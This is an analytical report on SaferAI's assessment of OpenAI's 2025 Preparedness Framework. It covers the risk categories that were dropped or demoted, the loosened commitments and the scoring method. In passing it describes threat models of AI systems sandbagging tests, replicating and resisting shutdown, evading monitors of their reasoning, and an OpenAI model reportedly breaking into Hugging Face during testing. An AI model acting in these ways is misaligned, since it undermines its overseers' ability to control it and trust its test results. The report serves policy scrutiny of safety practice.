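# SaferAI's assessment of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework

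## OpenAI's two frameworks and SaferAI's way of judging them

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company, which makes ChatGPT, tests its AI models for and what it must do when a model has them. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the new version at 33%, second among twelve companies and one point behind Anthropic. The score covers the whole revised document, and SaferAI's table of overall results has no separate score for the changes.

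Policies of this kind spread after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where companies promised to publish them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the study that contains SaferAI's score, found that twelve companies had kept the promise and six had not. The frameworks began as voluntary pledges, but lawmakers now rely on them. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. Changing "will" to "may" in a framework can therefore matter outside the company too.

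### The Beta version of 2023

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI committed to tracking four kinds of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without people. Each had four levels: low, medium, high and critical.

In the CBRN category, for example, a model was rated "low" if it helped no more than a textbook or search engine would. It was "medium" if it gave experts meaningfully better help in making a known weapon. It was "high" if, with its help, someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, could make a known weapon, or an expert could develop a new kind of threat. It was "critical" if, with its help, anyone could make a known weapon or an expert could create something as dangerous as the worst pathogens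 on the US government's list, or if the model could run the whole production cycle on its own once connected to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI planned to score each model twice. Testers would evaluate a version tuned for the misuse in question and without safeguards, which gave the pre-mitigation score. They would then run the same evaluations on the model with its safeguards in place, which gave the post-mitigation score. The pre-mitigation score determined how tightly OpenAI had to guard the model against theft. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below.

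In the document's worked example, a newly trained model scores "high" on persuasion before mitigation. OpenAI holds back the release, tightens security against the likely thieves (foreign disinformation groups), and adds safeguards until the model scores "medium" on the same tests. OpenAI then has an outside auditor check the result, if it can find a qualified one, before releasing the model.

A Preparedness team would do the testing and write a monthly report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, would review the evidence and recommend a course of action. The chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. In February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) restated its rule that it could deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below.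 It dropped that rule when it revised the framework two months later.

### SaferAI's review of January 2024

In January 2024, within weeks of the Beta version's publication, SaferAI sent OpenAI a short review of it for feedback. SaferAI compared the document with Anthropic's equivalent policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and preferred OpenAI's on five points.

SaferAI first praised how often OpenAI planned to test its models. OpenAI would test whenever effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase. SaferAI argued that more frequent tests were needed because some abilities appear quickly. Researchers had seen in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerge fully over a fivefold increase in computing power, so a dangerous ability might well emerge over a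 threefold increase, between Anthropic's tests. SaferAI also liked OpenAI's yearly safety drills, dedicated technical team and clear decision-making structure. It welcomed the board's power to overrule the chief executive, the search for unidentified risks ("unknown unknowns"), and the plan to forecast risks before training a model.

It also asked for ten improvements. The most basic was that OpenAI should tie its capability levels to risk, expressed as likelihood and severity. SaferAI wanted OpenAI to estimate the probability of scenarios such as an employee leaking a model that a bioterrorist then uses to kill 1% of the population. It wanted these estimates even if they spanned a factor of ten, and it wanted OpenAI to set its limits by the total. It thought many of the thresholds were too high, and called it unacceptable that OpenAI could train a model able to help an undergraduate craft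 a bioweapon under the information security of the time. It proposed "Google-level" security for training anything in the "medium" band and military-level security for "high". The other requests included outside members for the Safety Advisory Group, publication of test results, incident reporting between companies, and a plan for the better prompts and tools that users would discover after release.

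One of the ten was more technical and is relevant to what OpenAI did later. The Beta version left unclear how the company would bring a model back below a threshold. SaferAI described a naive method in which the company responds to a failed dangerous-capability test by going back to an earlier checkpoint, changing the training a little and trying again until the model passes. This selects for training recipes that are good at passing the test. The underlying ability may remain, and in the worst case the process favours models that perform worse under evaluation than they do in use.

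### Version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, gives four reasons for the revision. OpenAI wrote that its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards, but it now expected models that could, so it needed reliable safeguards. It was releasing improved models more often and wanted automated tests to keep pace. More companies were working at the frontier, which made it more important for OpenAI to share its thinking. It also had a year of its own and others' experience to draw on. OpenAI acknowledged borrowing from Meta's framework for its new criteria and following Anthropic in using paired reports. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented the changes as a tightening, with "stronger requirements" for what counts as reducing a risk enough.

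The new framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures at every covered deployment, if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (out of reach with the tools of about 2021), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualified. Five others became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without the same thresholds. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

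| | Beta version (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked areas | Cybersecurity; CBRN weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Areas for research only | None as a class; a standing search for unknown risks | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging (underperforming on tests); autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
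| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | "Medium" or below after mitigation | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | "High" or below after mitigation | At Critical, sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Main documents | Scorecard and monthly report | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report |
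| Final decision | Leadership, which the board can reverse | Leadership, which the board can reverse |

A model crosses the High threshold when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical threshold when it opens a route with no precedent. In AI self-improvement, a model reaches High when it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. For all three Tracked Categories, OpenAI's guideline at Critical is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security.

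OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or a laboratory study. If the model is at the High level, a Safeguards Report describes the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger protection. Leadership then decides, and can do so without the group's involvement.

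OpenAI now asks whether its Safety Advisory Group and leadership are satisfied with the safeguards, rather than whether the safeguarded model tests at "medium". There is a decent argument for the change. OpenAI called its old practice of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model flawed, and SaferAI had warned in 2024 about training models to pass such tests. OpenAI also moved towards some of SaferAI's other requests by committing to publish test results for major deployments and to treat any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. But the Safety Advisory Group remained internal and could choose whether to seek outside opinions, and OpenAI attached no probability of harm to any threshold.

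An appendix lists twelve changes, which cover, in order, the relation between capabilities, risks and safeguards; the two thresholds; the five criteria; the new Tracked Categories; the Research Categories; methods for drawing out a model's full abilities; safeguard guidelines for each risk; the two reports; the checking of safeguards; safety drills; marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other available systems already make possible; and governance. Most of the entries begin with a verb like "clarify", "define" or "provide". Safety drills, which SaferAI had praised, are the only item whose heading describes OpenAI doing less of something ("deprioritize"). The removal of persuasion is listed under an entry about updating the categories.

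In the entry on thresholds, OpenAI oddly justified removing "low" and "medium" by saying that those levels "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work, even though "medium" had been its ceiling for release as recently as February. The charitable reading is that only the boundary between "medium" and "high" ever had any practical effect, and that this boundary remains as the High threshold.

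Stelling and colleagues argue that without change logs and stated reasons for changes, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. OpenAI supplied both, but its log omits the loss of the testing schedule that SaferAI had specifically praised.

### How SaferAI arrives at a score

Stelling and colleagues rate only what a company has written in its framework, not its model cards, research papers or private practices. They aim to show companies what their peers have already promised, and to help regulators, investors and campaigners compare frameworks.

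They use 65 criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** how the company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and models the way a risk turns into harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** the most risk it will accept, and the measurable thresholds that follow from that limit.
- **Risk treatment:** security, safeguards against misuse and misalignment, and checks that they keep working.
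- **Risk governance:** who decides, who oversees and audits the decision, and what the public learns.

A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't address it. A score of 25% means partial treatment with sparse detail, 50% a structured approach with important gaps, 75% substantial detail with minor gaps, and 100% an exemplary commitment. The scale also includes 10% and 90%, because the raters wanted to distinguish a bare mention from no mention. Criteria carry different weights within a dimension. OpenAI's four dimension scores were 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%, which average to the published 33%.

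Discretionary language such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". The raters argue that a framework should let people examine a company's plans before the danger arrives, and that a plan the company is free to ignore gives them little to examine.

The benchmark comes from a 2025 paper by Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues describe it as aspirational and acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The raters define a "peer ceiling" as the highest score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. A company that matched it on every criterion would reach only 51%, so 33% should not be read as failing a test that competent companies pass.

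SaferAI is grading companies against a standard its own people helped to write. Siméon Campos, the lead author of the benchmark, also wrote the ratings with five others. SaferAI contributed to one of the rated frameworks too, that of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. It discloses the G42 work and publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 individual scores, so readers can check them. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it, but SaferAI acknowledges that choosing between, say, 25% and 50% is still a matter of judgment. The one-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that one framework is better than the other.

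### The framework in December 2026

Version 2 still appears to be the latest published version, though OpenAI is rewriting it. In May 2026 the company added a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In late July, OpenAI disbanded the team dedicated to these risks and spread its work across other teams, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Russian by iXBT in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026).

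The rewrite became public on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) points to the incident in which one of the company's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company believes the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. Both that article and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describe most of the document as dating from 2023. That is fair for the Critical cybersecurity threshold, which OpenAI had carried over with modest changes, but it understates how much the April 2025 revision changed.

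In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it seems not to have done so. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model at that level and linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework. By 18 November, OpenAI was describing new requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The Safety Advisory Group and a board committee were still in place. No finished version 3 appears to have come out by December.

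## The risk categories OpenAI dropped or downgraded

Cybersecurity is the only one of the Beta version's four tracked risk categories that OpenAI kept intact in the April 2025 revision. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It still tracks chemical and biological weapons, but it made nuclear and radiological weapons a Research Category. It also split up model autonomy. It still tracks AI self-improvement, but it only researches long-range autonomy (carrying out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction) and autonomous replication and adaptation (surviving, copying itself, gathering resources and resisting shutdown).

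The demotions matter in practice because OpenAI's duties to test at every covered deployment and prepare safeguards apply only to Tracked Categories. For Research Categories, OpenAI promised to develop threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to harm), work on better measurements and share summaries "where feasible". It also listed a "potential response" for each.

| Research Category | OpenAI's potential response |
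|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving |
| Sandbagging | Use tests that overcome it, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Turn it into a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require safeguards that withstand the behaviour |
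| Nuclear and radiological | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Version 2 responds to replication much less strictly than the Beta version did. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Beta version's "critical" level for autonomy, which a model could reach by surviving and replicating profitably in the wild with little instruction, by copying itself out despite the security measures of the time, or by doing AI research entirely on its own. A model that stayed at that level after mitigation could not be developed further. Under version 2, the ability to replicate might lead OpenAI to start tracking replication. Mowshowitz thinks that escape from OpenAI's servers still counts, under cybersecurity. Autonomous research now falls under AI self-improvement, with a higher threshold. The Beta version's example was finding and confirming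 a twofold gain in computing efficiency, while version 2's Critical level requires a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up in model progress.

### Five tests for tracking a risk

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates passes all of these tests:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
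- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, as OpenAI defines it.
- Net new: without frontier AI, the tools of about 2021 could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that kind of actor.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

It is odd to require that a risk be "measurable", because a risk as grave as any other can fail this criterion if the science of testing isn't good enough. Nuclear weapons seem to be an example. OpenAI argued that building one takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It did not say which criterion nuclear weapons fail, but most of its argument concerns measurability, and some concerns plausibility. The demotion caused little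 dispute. Mowshowitz, who disliked much of the revision, considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats and said he could live with the change.

Mowshowitz objected to how the framework treats autonomy. OpenAI wrote that self-improvement deserved tracking because it posed a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk of an acceleration in AI progress that would be hard to follow. It considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication not yet mature enough. Mowshowitz replied that autonomy was emerging rapidly, and cited RepliBench, a benchmark for autonomous replication released that same week, as evidence that models were already close to it. He also thinks it is hopeless to defend only against moves OpenAI can describe in detail, especially when a model might find others.

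OpenAI's definition of replication partly addresses this concern. The Research Category covers only models that replicate without using capabilities that OpenAI already tracks. A model that spreads by hacking into other companies' servers would therefore fall under cybersecurity and all its safeguards. OpenAI demoted only the remaining cases, such as a model that earns money and rents its own computers. The change is smaller than it first appears, although this depends on the cybersecurity tests catching the dangerous cases.

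### OpenAI's argument on persuasion

OpenAI gave its reasons for removing persuasion in a single paragraph, which comes to roughly this:

1. The Preparedness Framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm.
2. Persuasion risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion.
3. Many of the problems need remedies across society, such as labels showing where a piece of content came from. OpenAI supports these through C2PA, an industry body that works on the problem, and through state legislation in Florida and California.
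4. OpenAI's product rules can handle much of the rest. It prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, restricts their use in campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations.
5. OpenAI should therefore deal with persuasion outside the framework.

The first premise is a defensible choice about scope. The argument depends almost entirely on the second, which OpenAI asserted without naming the criterion that persuasion fails to meet. The third and fourth don't make up for this omission. OpenAI tracks biological weapons while also promising to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, so a risk can evidently need society-wide remedies and still belong in the framework.

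The argument also depends on how persuasive the model is assumed to be. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the Beta version defined the "critical" level as a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Such a model seems to pass most of the tests. If it could talk almost anyone into almost anything, it could talk laboratory staff or soldiers into acts that kill thousands, so the risk is plausible and severe. The risk is also net new, because no tool in 2021 could do this. It is harder to measure, because researchers can't ethically test whether a model will talk people into ruining their lives. But they can measure persuasion at lower stakes, for example by checking whether a conversation with a chatbot changes someone's mind.

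That leaves the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which was the only technical explanation Mowshowitz found for excluding persuasion. He agrees that being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out, but argues that persuasion could prevent the remedy, since people who have been persuaded may not want to undo anything. A model at the "critical" level could presumably also convince the people talking to it that it was nowhere near that level.

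So OpenAI's case is fairly good for the kinds of manipulation seen in 2025, such as propaganda and fake political accounts, but weak for the level of persuasion that the Beta version set as its limit. A model at that level may have been remote, but so were superhuman research agents, which OpenAI tracks. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, an article on the Beta version, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as expecting AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence".

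OpenAI also gave no separate reason for not making persuasion a Research Category, a label it created for capabilities that fail the five tests but could still contribute to severe harm. Failing a test would explain only why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. When Mowshowitz put the question to o3, OpenAI's own model, its answer recommended making persuasion a Research Category. The definition of long-range autonomy still covers some persuasion, since it includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", meaning attacks that work by tricking people.

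### What the critics said

Outside experts disagreed about the change, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The article includes OpenAI's general position but no replies to individual critics, so the closest thing to a reply is usually in version 2 of the framework.

Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context and that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. OpenAI addresses part of this in a footnote, explaining that it deliberately set a high bar for severe harm and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. That is a fair response for harm to an individual child, but it is less convincing for authoritarian states, where manipulation could affect a whole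 population.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. OpenAI wrote that it continues to study how persuasive its models are and to investigate misuse. But because the framework no longer covers persuasion, OpenAI isn't obliged to hold back a model, whatever that research finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop a risk from their guidelines just as their systems were getting closer to posing it. OpenAI said it revised the framework because experience had taught it how to prioritise risks, but it published no finding about persuasion that would justify lowering its priority.

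An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI gave the best defence of handling malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment. He thought the approach reasonable because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and much more amorphous than, say, help with a chemical weapon. He has a point. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories, and chatbots could presumably persuade people to believe them too. Training a model never to be convincing would be much harder than training it to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent.

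Still, OpenAI says its Research Categories are for risks that are important and hard to measure. The researcher's argument supports removing persuasion from the tracked list better than OpenAI's argument did, but it doesn't support removing persuasion from the framework.

### Why SaferAI still ranked OpenAI first

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 32% for risk identification, a score made up of three parts. This was the highest of the twelve companies, ahead of Anthropic's 26% and twice the median of 16%.

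| Part of the score | Weight | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Covering known risks and justifying exclusions | 40% | 63% |
| Searching for unknown risks | 20% | 0% |
| Modelling how risks turn into harm | 40% | 18% |

OpenAI's 63% score for known risks was the highest of any company and accounts for about 25 of OpenAI's 32 points. It is the average of 75% for covering the risks in the literature and 50% for explaining what the company left out.

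On coverage, the raters gave OpenAI credit for Research Categories as risks it monitors "to a lesser extent", so demoting a risk lowered the score much less than removing it would have. They even counted the breakup of autonomy in OpenAI's favor, commending it for separating long-range autonomy, sandbagging, replication and the undermining of safeguards. Their main text mistakenly calls these "tracked subcategories", though OpenAI only researches them. The raters did not score coverage higher because OpenAI excluded persuasion and because its justifications had scored no more than 50%.

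In assessing these justifications, the raters praised OpenAI for publishing its criteria and for linking its decision on nuclear weapons to an account of how the harm could occur. They were less satisfied with its treatment of persuasion, and wanted to know which criteria persuasion fails and why OpenAI thinks so. They also suspected that the "measurable" criterion was too strict, because the lack of a good evaluation is no reason to dismiss a risk. They suggested that OpenAI support its exclusions with academic literature, threat modelling that outsiders can inspect, or validation by named experts. They also asked for a more structured process than a promise to review the research "periodically".

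Half marks was a high score on the known-risks criterion. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less, mostly because they didn't explain why they left risks out. Google DeepMind is the only company that covers all four areas SaferAI suggests, including harmful manipulation, yet it came second with 43%. Under this scheme, a company that drops a risk and gives reasons can score higher than one that keeps the risk but explains its other omissions badly.

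OpenAI scored 32% on risk identification. Coverage makes up a fifth of that score, and OpenAI got 75% on coverage, so any marks it lost there for dropping persuasion lowered its risk identification score by at most five points. OpenAI's first place shows that it documented its choice of risks better than its peers did, but is poor evidence that the choice was right.

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI a low score on risk modelling, partly because it develops its detailed threat models after deciding which categories to track. They argued that the models should inform that decision. They gave partial credit for the "plausible" test, which requires some causal path at the outset. But OpenAI had not published the models or set out a clear method for building them, and outside experts contributed to them without independently validating them. Meta, which publishes concrete threat scenarios,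 scored 41% on this part.

### The lost search for unknown risks

OpenAI scored 0% in the table on looking for unknown risks, which it had previously committed to do. In the Beta version of the framework, it promised a "dedicated workstream" for identifying and adding new categories of risk as they emerged, and acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI's change log does not list the removal of this commitment. Stelling and colleagues mention the earlier commitment in a footnote to their finding that such commitments have nearly vanished. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for unknown risks, and the other four scored 10%.

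Version 2 provides for expert red-teaming to check whether a model has crossed a threshold OpenAI has already defined. The raters also wanted a commitment to look for risks that nobody has listed, and for changes in familiar ones. For instance, a model that can take in much longer texts might become better at tasks it has never seen before, which could change the danger it poses in an area OpenAI already tracks. The raters asked OpenAI to specify the method, resources and expertise for this search, and to have outsiders conduct one as well.

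SaferAI rarely compares OpenAI's two versions directly, but in an appendix Stelling and colleagues list three changes since the Beta version that lowered OpenAI's scores. The first is the loss of the work on "unknown unknowns". They write that OpenAI would have scored higher on risk identification if it had kept that emphasis, though they don't estimate by how much. The other two changes concern safety drills and marginal risk. Persuasion is not on the list, even though its exclusion counted against OpenAI on coverage. By SaferAI's weights, a perfect search for unknown risks would be worth 20 points on risk identification, while OpenAI could gain at most 5 from better coverage.

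Mowshowitz connects the two losses, arguing that OpenAI used to treat unknown risks as a threat in their own right and now plans to revise the framework once they become known, which defeats the purpose. OpenAI does review its Tracked Categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant, and it draws on academics, industry bodies and the US government. These reviews should catch risks that others have noticed, but they are less likely to catch one that first appears in OpenAI's newest model, which outsiders have had no chance to examine. Methods for finding such risks already exist. Stelling and colleagues cite published work on open-ended red-teaming, and note that Campos and colleagues' benchmark paper treats the model card for OpenAI's GPT-4o as a foundation for this kind of exploration.

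### Manipulation returns in a legal document

In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for its legal duties. The term means the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. The document also covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. It uses a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework, and includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

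OpenAI makes a general commitment not to deploy a covered model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to document why it considers the risk of any model it does deploy acceptable. It defines three capability tiers for cyber offence and CBRN weapons, and the upper two closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. Harmful manipulation has a heading but no tiers, so no defined level of persuasive ability would oblige OpenAI to act. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and repeats its view that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three areas, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

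Loss of control gets more detail. A model reaches the middle tier when it matches human experts on long, complex work and can reliably evade detection, even by people monitoring its written reasoning. At the top tier, it outperforms the best experts and can gather resources despite active countermeasures. These tiers restore some of what OpenAI had demoted when it split up autonomy, but OpenAI calls them exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement. CBRN nominally includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but its upper two tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI repeats its 2025 argument about classified information.

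The new document leaves the Preparedness Framework in place and does not restore persuasion to it. OpenAI will still use the older framework where its own practices go beyond the law, and the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to it for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. But OpenAI has designated the newer document as its framework for SB-53, the law that carries fines. Manipulation is therefore now covered by the policy with the clearer legal force, although that policy sets no manipulation threshold against which OpenAI's compliance could be checked. If OpenAI adds one, outsiders should be able to see it, because the company has promised to publish material changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days.

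## The commitments OpenAI reworded

The April 2025 revision loosened several of OpenAI's commitments on how it will handle risks in the categories the framework covers. How much the framework protects people depends on those commitments.

Stelling and colleagues give the most credit to firm commitments, in which the company specifies what it will do and under what conditions.

| | Beta version | Version 2 | OpenAI's change log |
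|---|---|---|---|
| Release | "Medium" or below after mitigation | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Mentions the end of "medium" and the new way of judging safeguards |
| Testing schedule | Includes every doubling of effective computing power and every major algorithmic breakthrough | Before covered deployments; during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it | Silent |
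| Safety drills | Recommended at least yearly | None | "Deprioritize" |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results and mitigations | If OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants them, "when available and feasible" | Silent |
| Competitors | No provision | OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | "Clarify our focus on marginal risk" |

Both of the changes missing from the log concern testing: how often OpenAI does it, and whether anyone outside the company checks the results.

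### When OpenAI can release a model

The old release rule was less definite than it looks. OpenAI (2023) called its own risk levels speculative, and in one passage it said it was "aiming" to keep models at "medium". Still, the rule produced a score that people could compare with a limit.

The verb in version 2 is just as strong, since a High model "must" have sufficient safeguards before release. The vagueness is in the word "sufficiently", which the Safety Advisory Group interprets case by case. OpenAI gave it some content. To show that it has dealt with misuse, the company has to establish one or more of these claims for every plausible route to severe harm:

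- Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, even with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its refusals).
- Usage monitoring: if the model does help, people or automated monitors catch the user before the harm grows too large.
- Trust-based access: the people who can use the model won't use it for this kind of harm.

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 75% for stating what safeguards against misuse must achieve, the highest score of the twelve companies. They didn't give full marks because "sufficiently minimize" needs more detail and OpenAI hadn't described the standard for Critical models. OpenAI got 10% for numerical targets, and no company scored higher. The raters were looking for something like a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI does plan to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but it chooses the threshold while preparing a particular deployment,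 so readers of the framework can't know it in advance.

OpenAI also listed claims it could make about a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, such as that the model can't act autonomously or that people and other AI systems would detect and stop it. SaferAI gave this 50%, again the top score, while eight companies scored zero in this area.

OpenAI did worse on security, scoring only 10% for saying what its measures have to achieve. It filled about two pages with practices for High models, including multi-factor authentication, limits on staff access and regular outside audits, but the list doesn't specify which attackers these practices must stop. G42 scored 90% because it named the attackers, saying its security should make theft very unlikely even by organised criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups.

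All of these judgements depend on how much risk OpenAI will accept, which it never states. Stelling and colleagues would like a limit such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a rough size but no probability, so "sufficiently minimize" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. The raters gave the framework 50% for describing unacceptable outcomes in words and 10% for a tolerance that includes probabilities. The earlier term, "medium", had no probability attached either, so the revision didn't cause the low score. It may also be unfair to expect a probability, because Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that don't exist yet.

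### How often OpenAI tests

In the Beta version, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included running them whenever effective compute had more than doubled. SaferAI had praised this schedule.

Version 2 ties testing to releases. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, any agent that substantially advances the frontier (even one used only inside the company), and any existing model whose conditions of use change significantly. It tests a model during development only if its forecasts and threat models suggest the model could pose a severe risk at that stage.

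Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 0% for evaluation frequency. They want companies to repeat tests both at fixed intervals and as training scales up. Anthropic does both and got 100%. Naver, a South Korean company that came second to last overall, got 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

A score of zero seems harsh, since a company that releases models often and tests each one will test often. OpenAI could also argue that computing power has become a poor trigger for testing. It wrote that advances in reasoning can now unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so a model could become dangerous without any doubling of computing power. That would be a good reason to switch to a better trigger, such as a calendar date, but OpenAI didn't add one. The lack of a replacement matters most for the Critical threshold, which applies during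 development, when there is no upcoming release to prompt a test.

OpenAI does much better at trying to draw out as much of a model's ability in tests as a determined attacker could. It scored 90% on this, more than any other company. Its testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (the tools and instructions that let a model carry out long tasks).

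Even here, OpenAI narrowed a promise. In the Beta version, it said it would also test models fine-tuned, or given extra training, for the particular kind of misuse. In version 2, it says testers should match their methods to the access that attackers would have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can retrain it. The narrower promise is reasonable for a model that customers can reach only through OpenAI's servers, unless someone steals the model and does the fine-tuning that OpenAI's testers skipped. The change log describes this part of the revision as "more detail", and Stelling and colleagues don't include the narrowing among the changes that lowered OpenAI's scores.

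### Drills and outside checks

The safety drills were rehearsals for a fast-moving emergency. OpenAI wanted them to build "muscle memory" and show how it would respond under pressure from its own business and culture. The Safety Advisory Group was to call for the drills, with a "recommended" minimum of one a year.

"Deprioritize" understates the change to drills, which version 2 mentions only in its change log. OpenAI explained that it was moving to a "more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards. But red-teaming tests whether a safeguard holds, not whether people know what to do when one has failed, which a drill would show. A drill would also have been a good way to test the fast-track procedure that OpenAI kept for urgent risks.

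Stelling and colleagues write that OpenAI would have scored higher if it had kept the drills. They count drills toward a company's score for strong risk culture. OpenAI got 10% on that measure, while Nvidia, which commits to regular drills, got 75%.

The change to outside checks is larger, and OpenAI didn't announce it. In the Beta version, qualified independent third parties "will" audit the evaluations and mitigations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. The Safety Advisory Group would decide how often. In version 2, outsiders evaluate a model's capabilities only if OpenAI decides the deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Similar conditions apply to outside tests of safeguards.

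There is a case for the hedging, because OpenAI may not want to promise something that depends on other people. Few organisations can competently test a model for help with biological weapons, and a laboratory study can take a long time. But the Beta version had already allowed for most of this, since an auditor who couldn't reproduce a result could review the method, and OpenAI could set the pace.

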